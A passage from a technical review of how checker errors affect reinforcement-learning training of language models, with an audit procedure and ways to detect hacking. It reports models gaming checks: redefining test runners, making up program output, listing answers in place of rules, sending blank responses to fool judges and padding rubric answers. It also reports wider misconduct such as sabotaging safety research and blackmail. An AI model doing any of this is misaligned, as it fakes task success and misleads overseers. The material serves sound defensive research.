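| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

In the second row, which has the same error rates as the worked example, the model gained 5.8 points, compared with 8.0 when it was trained with correct verdicts. At J = 0 it barely improved. When J was below zero, its ability collapsed, even though the checker was only slightly worse than a coin toss.

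The two rows at J = 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for late training, but those formulas imply the opposite, since they give the fastest late progress when there are no false negatives. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a better explanation. On a prompt with a 12.8% pass rate, the checker with only false negatives passes few responses, so the standard deviation is small and each pass counts for more. By the formula above, the average update is 2.3 times as large as with the checker that has only false positives. In groups of eight, it is only about 1.25 times as large, because many groups contain no pass. Once the policy solves nearly everything, false negatives should become the more harmful error.

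The claim that random errors only slow training is less secure. All of the noisy runs were still behind when training stopped, so the experiment can't show that they would have caught up. The claim also doesn't hold with a KL penalty. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) extended Mroueh's recursion to random errors and proved that they lower the pass rate at which the policy settles, however long training lasts. In Mroueh's example with a starting pass rate of 20% and β = 1, a checker with a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 lowers the final pass rate from 68% to about 51%.

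How much noise a model tolerates also varies in ways that J doesn't predict. Gupta and Joshi collect several such results:

- Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, when the verdicts for 40% of the questions were the reverse of the truth. It reached 75.9% with correct verdicts. J was only 0.2.
- Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of verdicts reversed, although J was 0.4.
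- In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, random errors cost between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. Those runs left out the usual clipping of large updates, and restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.
- Random rewards, for which J is zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

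Researchers still disagree about how to explain the last result. Clipping may strengthen habits the model already had, or Qwen may have seen the test problems before. Either way, a rising test score on an old benchmark is poor evidence that the checker works.

### Errors that repeat

Real checkers' errors are rarely random. A test suite that accepts a certain wrong program accepts it every time, and a judge that gives higher scores for a certain phrase does so in every response that contains it.

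J can be close to 1 even when a policy can learn to exploit the checker's errors. Suppose a policy uses an ordinary method in 95% of its responses and is right in 20% of those. The other 5% contain a certain word and are always wrong, but the checker passes anything with that word. It makes no other errors. Of every 100 responses, 19 are right and 81 are wrong, and the checker passes 5 of the wrong ones, so the false-positive rate is 6% and J is 0.94. But responses with the word always get a reward of 1, while the ordinary method averages 0.2. Training therefore favors the word, and accuracy can fall to zero.

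Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on errors of this kind in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 500 steps on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and added different errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Before training, the model answered 20.6% of the sums correctly at the temperature used in training.

| Error added to the checker | Accuracy after training |
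|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Random: passes half of the wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Random: fails half of the right answers | 84.1% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right value | 69.2% |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

The last three rules never fail a right answer, so J equals 1 minus the false-positive rate and can't go below zero. Rad and colleagues' model would predict no collapse under any of them, because it assumes every wrong answer has the same chance of passing.

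The two words led to different results because the model behaved differently with each. With "python", it wrote code it couldn't run and made up the output. It mostly used "Certainly" as an opening word and then solved the problem properly. Training then stalled because nearly every response passed, leaving GRPO almost no differences in reward to compare.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity they call *conditional advantage*. They compute each response's advantage using the true verdicts, then average it over the responses that contain the pattern. A negative value means that responses with the pattern are worse than the rest of their group. They then trained OLMo3-7B with dozens of three-word phrases as triggers:

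| Phrase that always passes | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Common phrases that accompanied wrong answers caused collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear before the policy learned to use them. Phrases that accompanied right answers spread whether they were common or rare, and stopped progress early.

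The effect of an error also depends on how consistently the checker makes it. When the "python" rule passed wrong answers only half the time, the models didn't learn to use it and training was close to normal. This may be because a right answer then received twice the average reward of a wrong answer containing "python". When the rule passed wrong answers 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer ended in complete collapse.

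Lowering the false-positive rate doesn't always help. The researchers changed the rule that accepts nearby answers so that it accepted them on only one side of the right value. This removed about half of the initial false positives, but the final results were worse, apparently because the rule now pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

Repeatable false negatives were much less harmful. In an extreme case, the checker failed every response written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and, after that delay, improved as usual. A checker that fails every response to one kind of question would be worse, because the policy could not earn a reward on those questions however it answered.

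The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model, but all of these experiments used one arithmetic task and artificial errors. The damage also depended on the policy. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined the base model had no effect on it.

### A weak test suite in actual use

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied repeatable errors already present in a real set of tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the results.

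MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has about three tests per task, and wrong programs often pass them. A later project, MBPP+, added about 105 generated tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on 250 tasks, using the original tests for the reward in one arm and the added tests in the other. The arms were otherwise the same, with five seeds each and 400 steps per run.

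The arm trained with the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward than the arm trained with the added tests. When both were scored with the added tests on 292 held-out tasks, it finished 0.20 points behind. The upper limit of the estimated gap was 0.75 points, half the maximum acceptable loss of 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance. Most of the extra reward was therefore inflation and had little effect on what the model could do.

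A false positive here is a program that passes the original tests but fails the added ones, which also contain mistakes. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded false positives and judged 47.57% of them to be truly wrong. The others failed because of faulty tests, invalid inputs, differences in convention or time limits. The estimate is rough, with an interval from 36% to 61%, and was 69% before Zhang refined the rules for excusing a program. The share was 45% and 63% in two other model families.

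These errors were as repeatable as the "python" rule but did little damage, probably because each weak test suite accepts different mistakes. A wrong program that passes on one task doesn't help on the next, whereas "python" worked on every problem. Consistent with this, Zhang also found that false positives made up about 15% of rewarded responses at both the start and end of training, and that the untrained models already produced most of the same wrong outputs.

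The result covers models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short tasks and 400 steps. Runs of 800 steps with the two other families showed no growth in false positives, although the test for one family was too weak to rule out growth. With five seeds, Zhang couldn't reliably detect a true gap of 0.2 to 1.5 points. Larger models on longer tasks may find mistakes in the checker that carry over from one task to another.

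Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model and, among those that passed the original tests, computed the share that failed the added tests. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false positives that training later rewarded. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would have removed about half of those false positives.

### Error rates by type of checker

Programs that compare mathematical answers with a reference answer err mostly by rejecting correct ones. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) measured this without human graders by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so any rejection had to be a mistake. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites.

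Two of the four checkers were the same library, math-verify, at different settings, and they accepted 79.9% and 53.8%. At the better setting, 93% of the failures came from spaces and punctuation, such as a period after the answer. These failures are easy to fix. Real models may produce such variations more or less often than the test did, so the percentages aren't estimates of the error rate in training.

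One of the checkers also passed wrong answers. It rejected answers that were off by one when the correct number was below 10,000, but accepted them when it was 10,000 or more. This happened because the checker tolerated errors of up to 0.01% of the correct value, which is 1 at 10,000. On a training set with mostly small numbers, this flaw would barely affect the overall false-positive rate.

Gupta and Joshi give both error rates for three checkers of mathematical answers, from which J follows:

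| Checker | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching rules, on MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model, on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on other data | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

Rule-based checkers do much worse outside mathematics. In one comparison, they passed 86% to 93% of right answers to mathematics questions but only 35% to 58% of those to general science questions. For questions like the latter, a language model may be the better checker despite its false positives, provided the policy can't learn to trigger them.

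Test suites for code mostly err by passing wrong programs. An automated attacker found a wrong fix that passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Adding tests can cause the opposite error: when language models wrote new tests to catch such wrong fixes, 61.9% were defective and rejected the correct fix.

Ray tested which repairs to a checker reduce its errors most. A deliberately loose mathematics checker, which accepted the first number anywhere in the response, passed 83% of wrong responses. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 23%, and also comparing numbers exactly cut it to zero. A loose code checker passed 55% of wrong programs. This fell to 26% when the checker stopped accepting printed text as a result, and to zero when it also ran hidden tests. Ray generated the wrong responses from known types of mistake, so zero means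 only that the checker caught those types.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a designer knows both error rates, a simple formula recovers the true reward on average:

corrected reward = (r − FPR)/J

With the rates from the worked example, a pass becomes 0.8/0.7, or 1.14, and a failure becomes −0.2/0.7, or −0.29. A correct response passes 90% of the time, so its average reward is 1, while the average for a wrong response is 0.

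Under GRPO, the correction has to come after the division by the standard deviation, which would otherwise cancel it. If the error rates are the same for every prompt, the correction only multiplies the updates by a constant, much like raising the learning rate. If the rates differ between types of prompt, it can also restore the weight of prompts with less reliable verdicts. The correction also amplifies sampling noise, a serious problem when J is small.

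El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of existing reward models from labeled data and used them to correct the training updates. Accuracy rose by up to 6.7 points on mathematics and 1.5 points on code. Another method in Gupta and Joshi's survey needs only the false-negative rate, which it estimates during training by having a small model recheck about 10% of the rejected responses. It gained 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

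Both methods assume random errors. The second failed when the reference answers were wrong in the same way as the model's own mistakes, even though it used the true error rates. Nobody has tested either method on a false positive that the policy can learn to produce. The formula would not stop the policy from learning it, because every pass still gets the same reward.

For such errors, occasional access to a reliable checker works better. Egashira and colleagues used a perfect checker on one step in ten, and the runs that had stalled mostly recovered. They needed it on every second step to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning, so the faulty checker gave all responses the same reward and the reliable one determined what the policy learned.

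### An audit procedure

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a list of what researchers should report about a checker. A designer can combine that list with the tests above into the following procedure.

1. Record the checker's version, its settings for extracting answers and the limit on response length. Choose a separate grader for the final evaluation, so that the same mistake can't inflate both the reward and the test.

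2. Run responses with known verdicts. The right ones should include the reference answers with an added period, a line break or an equivalent fraction. The wrong ones should include answers that are off by one, empty responses, and responses that mention the correct number but conclude with another. Repair what fails before paying anyone to grade.

3. Sample one response from the current policy for each of several hundred training prompts, and have people grade them without seeing the verdicts. Compute both error rates and J, with an interval, for each type of task, and count missing verdicts separately. Where the interval for J includes zero, fix the checker or leave that type of task out.

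4. Read the false positives and look for a shared phrase, format or shortcut. For each candidate, find out how common it is and whether responses that contain it are right less often than others to the same prompt. (This takes several responses per prompt.) A common pattern that goes with wrong answers calls for a repair even if J is 0.95. A sample of 250 responses has a 92% chance of including a pattern that occurs in 1% of them, so very rare ones can escape.

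5. For code, run 16 programs per task against a larger test suite and rank the tasks by how many wrong programs the original tests accept. Inspect the worst suites by hand, since some of the disagreements will come from mistakes in the larger suite.

6. During training, grade a small sample of new responses with the most reliable checker available and plot the result next to the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the reliable score stalls or falls, stop and return to step 4. Measure both error rates again at the end, because the trained policy writes different responses from the one in step 3.

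## Comparing and detecting reward hacking under pass/fail and graded rewards

The most damaging checker errors are the ones a policy can learn to cause, so a designer will want to know whether pass/fail or graded rewards are easier to game. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) states that sparse rewards, which score only the outcome, are harder to hack because they offer fewer degrees of freedom. Other researchers expect graded rewards to be harder to hack because they check more of the work. The most direct comparison found almost no difference in how often a model cheats, but each scheme also leads to its own kind of cheating.

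### The same loophole under two rewards

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on programming problems. The model could cheat by redefining the function that runs the tests, so that a wrong program would pass. One reward gave credit only for passing every test, and the other gave credit for the share of tests passed.

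Reward hacking became widespread slightly later under partial credit than under pass/fail rewards, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The first hack didn't come later under partial credit, but hacking took longer to become widespread after it. By the end of training, the rates of hacking barely differed.

Wong and colleagues found that the first 50 hacks received a lower average advantage under partial credit, probably because honest attempts also earned some reward and raised the group's mean. For example, if one response in a group of 16 cheats and the other 15 are honest but incomplete, those 15 earn nothing under pass/fail but can earn something under partial credit, which raises the mean against which the cheating response is compared.

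| Response | Advantage, all-tests reward | Advantage, pass-rate reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and gets full marks | +3.87 | +1.62 |
| Passes 80% of the tests (each of five) | −0.26 | +1.04 |
| Passes 40% (each of five) | −0.26 | −0.11 |
| Passes none (each of five) | −0.26 | −1.26 |

Partial credit cuts the hack's advantage by more than half, but the hack still has the largest advantage in the group. A response with full marks cannot score below the group's mean under either reward, so training keeps reinforcing it. This fits the finding that both rewards lead to about the same amount of cheating.

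The loophole earns full reward under both pass/fail and graded rewards, so the comparison doesn't cover tricks that earn reward only through partial credit, such as the brute-force programs that pass most tests but can never pass them all.

Yang (2026), in *Physics-R1*, compared the two kinds of reward on physics problems, using an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model. The pass/fail reward checked only the final answer. The graded reward added credit for formatting, consistent units, well-formed symbols and obeying conservation laws. After 60 steps, the pass/fail version scored 4.9 to 8.9 points higher than the graded version on three open-ended tests and 0.7 points lower on a fourth.

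Yang's explanation is that the extra credit matters only when it changes the order of responses within a group, which happens mostly among wrong answers, so the model learns to make wrong answers look like good physics. This is plausible, but Yang didn't measure how often this happened or remove the extra reward terms one at a time. The comparison also used a single seed. The largest gap is no bigger than the variation between seeds, since the other two pass/fail runs scored about 11 points higher on that test than the run in the comparison. The 6.4-point gap on a new set of olympiad problems is more convincing, because the pass/fail scores there had a standard deviation of only 1.7 points.

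### Listing answers instead of finding a rule

To game a pass/fail reward, a policy has to find wrong responses that pass the check. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a clear case in logic puzzles about trains. The model reads each train's description and direction (east or west), then must write a rule that explains the pattern, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The checker applies the rule to the same trains and passes it if it predicts every direction correctly.

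Some models listed the eastbound trains by name instead of writing a rule. In a less obvious version, the model wrote what looked like a rule, but its condition was a long list of individual cars.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same response again. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. They gave each model 1,000 tasks, 250 of them in the hardest tier. In the table, a task counts as solved only if the response also works after the renaming.

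| Model | Hardest tasks solved | Shortcuts on hardest tasks | Shortcuts on all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23% | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2% | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 0 | 0 |

The original check would have given GPT-5 nano about 77% on the hardest tasks, compared with GPT-5's 50%. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini solved more tasks but also took more shortcuts.

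Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to RLVR because none of the models they believe were trained without it took any. The table alone isn't enough to show this, since OpenAI hasn't published how it trained its models, and OLMo-3 32B took no shortcuts despite going through RLVR. OLMo-3.1, which had the same kind of training for longer, took 13.

A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the original check and one with the renamed version. In the first run, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. The original check's score then kept rising while the renamed check's score leveled off, and the gap reached 3.5 points out of 10 by the end. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero. The stricter check was enough to remove the incentive to hack the reward, without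 a more finely graded score.

### Winning over a judge with nothing

Fooling a judge can take even less effort. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which Llama-3-70B passed responses containing only a single symbol or a stock opening 81% of the time on average. The rate was 67% for Qwen2.5-72B and 6% for OpenAI's o1. In one training run that used a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

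In another cited study, a policy trained on mathematics problems against a pass/fail judge collapsed in 5 of 10 seeds. Most of the collapsed runs settled on empty responses within about 170 steps.

In that study, training the judge to reject the strings that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses the researchers had seen across two sets of problems. But another search found new strings that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. A designer can at least use a simple rule to reject blank responses before the judge sees them.

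Switching to a graded score wouldn't remove the incentive to exploit the judge. A string that causes the judge to answer "yes" also raises the probability the judge assigns to "yes", so it gets a high reward under either scheme.

### Why some errors spread and others die out

An empty response can fool a judge on every problem, whereas the leaky Python test suites in the previous section each accepted different mistakes. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied the effect of this difference in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems. The checker passed the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem, which kept the false-positive rate constant. Only the number of problems sharing the same wrong answer varied.

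Before training, wrong answers made up about 13% of the passes. When every problem had its own wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and the model reached 97% accuracy. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, and accuracy reached only 84%.

The cause is that an update on one problem also changes the model's answers to the others. Suppose the checker accepts a certain wrong answer on a share u of the problems, and the policy's pass rate is V. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the wrong answer has an advantage of 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails. The average over all problems is

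u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

If the checker accepts a wrong answer on 30% of problems, training therefore makes the model give that answer more often while the pass rate is below 30% and less often once it is above 30%. This assumes that the model gives the wrong answer equally often on every problem and that updates carry over equally between problems. The paper's formula weights problems by how often the model gives the answer and how much updates carry over. When each problem had its own copy of the network, so that nothing could carry over, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer no longer mattered.

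How far a shared error spreads depends on the training settings. In the main experiment, the ten runs in which all problems shared one wrong answer ended with between 2% and 56% of passes wrong. With GRPO and groups of eight, the share of wrong passes rose by 66 percentage points on average when all problems shared one wrong answer, and fell by 10 points when each problem had its own wrong answer.

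Li and colleagues also compared two repairs to a checker, each of which removed the same number of errors. Accuracy was 98.7% after fixing the error that all problems shared and 90.9% after fixing the scattered ones. At a higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The reward was at least 97% of the maximum after either repair, so a designer watching only the reward would have missed the difference.

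This suggests first repairing the mistakes that the policy already makes on many prompts. The researchers planted the errors themselves and didn't test the idea on a language model, so the size of the gap may differ in practice.

### Collecting easy points from a rubric

Under a graded reward, a policy can game the total even if the judge grades every item correctly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how this happens with additive rubrics, which score each criterion separately and add up the points.

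The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of training, such as whether an emergency referral is easy to find. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral not be buried in a long text.

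The researchers could see the incentive before training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recording how many points the reward rose or fell.

| Edit | Additive rubric | Grouped rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Reword without changing the meaning | about +1 | about +1 |
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
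| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

With the additive rubric, deleting the key advice lowered the score by about as much as a harmless rewording could change it. Naming one extra item raised the score eight times as much as the deletion lowered it.

The researchers' remedy is a grouped rubric, which sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of care. A response earns a group's points only if it meets all of that group's criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

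| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Additive rubric | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Additive rubric, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Grouped rubric with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| The same, with four levels of credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| All criteria in a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
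| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The successful variations all stopped rewarding each criterion separately. Scoring each group of criteria on four levels worked about as well as pass/fail, so the improvement didn't depend on pass/fail scoring. Length wasn't the main problem either, since answers that were 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. Putting all the criteria in a single group also worked, but then every response received the same reward in about two thirds of the sampled response groups, which left GRPO nothing to learn from in those groups.

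No version came close to the untrained model's appropriateness. The researchers note that points still add up across groups, so extra material still raises the score. A language model did all of this grading, using the physicians' criteria. The effect of additive rubrics on appropriateness also varied by subject, with a drop of 11 points in science and 7 in dialogue but a rise of 16 in writing.

Adding up scores causes a similar problem when a model grades each step of a solution. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites work that identified summing step scores as a main cause of reward hacking and greatly reduced the hacking by using the lowest step score instead. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, adding three trivial steps that each score 0.9 raises the sum from 2.0 to 4.7, but the minimum stays at 0.2.

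### From cheating on tests to wider misbehavior

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that models trained in coding environments where they learned to cheat also began to misbehave in unrelated situations. The models reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. Models trained this way still learned to cheat, but they mostly did not misbehave in other situations.

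*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Its 103 programming problems had deliberately wrong tests, so the model could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to cheat scored worse on evaluations of misconduct, which included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. Models trained with an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Training in an environment without the loopholes also kept misconduct low.

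The remedy has limits. Jose and Stastny tried giving the model the same message in advance, through about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as acceptable. When asked, the model agreed that cheating was acceptable, but after it learned to cheat it behaved worse than models without this preparation. They also mention another replication in which inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit.

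*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested whether cheating persists after the prompt stops inviting it. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, cheated almost every time while the training prompt invited it, and almost never once the invitation was removed. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the models changed in other ways. Closing the loophole is safer where possible, because under inoculation prompting the model still practices the cheat.

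Jose and Stastny didn't test whether partial credit would change the outcome. Partial credit barely changed the final rate of cheating in the comparison by Wong and colleagues, so there is little reason to expect it to prevent the wider effects.

### Signs to watch during training

You can't detect this kind of gaming from the reward curve, because wrong responses that pass raise it as much as correct ones do. If a policy passes 50% of the time and 10% of its passes are wrong, it is correct 45% of the time. If the pass rate then rises to 60% but 30% of passes are wrong, it is correct only 42% of the time.

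Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that even a complete record of training, with every prompt, response, verdict and gradient, is not enough in general to show whether the passing responses were right. Training uses only the verdicts, so the record would look the same either way. Finding out requires outside information about correctness, which audits can provide. Suppose people grade 50 randomly chosen passes and raise an alarm if at least ten are wrong. They will raise a false alarm about 2% of the time if 10% of all passes are wrong, and a correct one 96% of the time if 30% are.

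As in the audit procedure, the clearest sign of reward hacking is a reward that keeps rising while an independent check doesn't. The check needs different criteria, not just a different judge. In the medical experiment, one judge graded both coverage and appropriateness, and the problem showed only when the criteria changed. A second judge may also share the first one's weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to satisfy a reasoning judge and in doing so also fooled the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality. Checks should start early, because in a repeat of the medical experiment appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 steps.

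Another sign is that responses suddenly become alike. A designer can log the share of blank responses, the most common opening words and the median length, which takes almost no compute. Length can fall or rise. Policies that fooled judges often gave blank responses, while the medical model's answers became four times as long. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that filled its answers to school mathematics problems with brackets and HTML tags. The judge's score rose sharply, but accuracy on the test set peaked early. The size of the gradient also grew when the hacking began, so it is worth logging too, although the paper warns that it can mislead for some rewards.

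A third test is to change details that shouldn't matter and score the responses again. The designer can rename the objects in a logic puzzle, test a program on new inputs, or reword a response scored by a judge or reward model. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which a policy trained on a model's step-by-step scores lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its solutions. Making the same changes to known good responses first shows how much of a drop comes from the changes themselves.

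A policy can still learn to cheat after its attempts decline. In experiments where the policy could alter its own checker, early attempts failed and became less common, but later ones succeeded. This happened most readily when the policy rarely earned rewards honestly.

Repairing a faulty judge may not be enough to recover a run that has already collapsed. If the policy writes only blank responses, each one gets a reward of 1 from the faulty judge and 0 from the repaired one. The rewards are all equal in both cases, so every advantage is zero and the designer has to restart from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.
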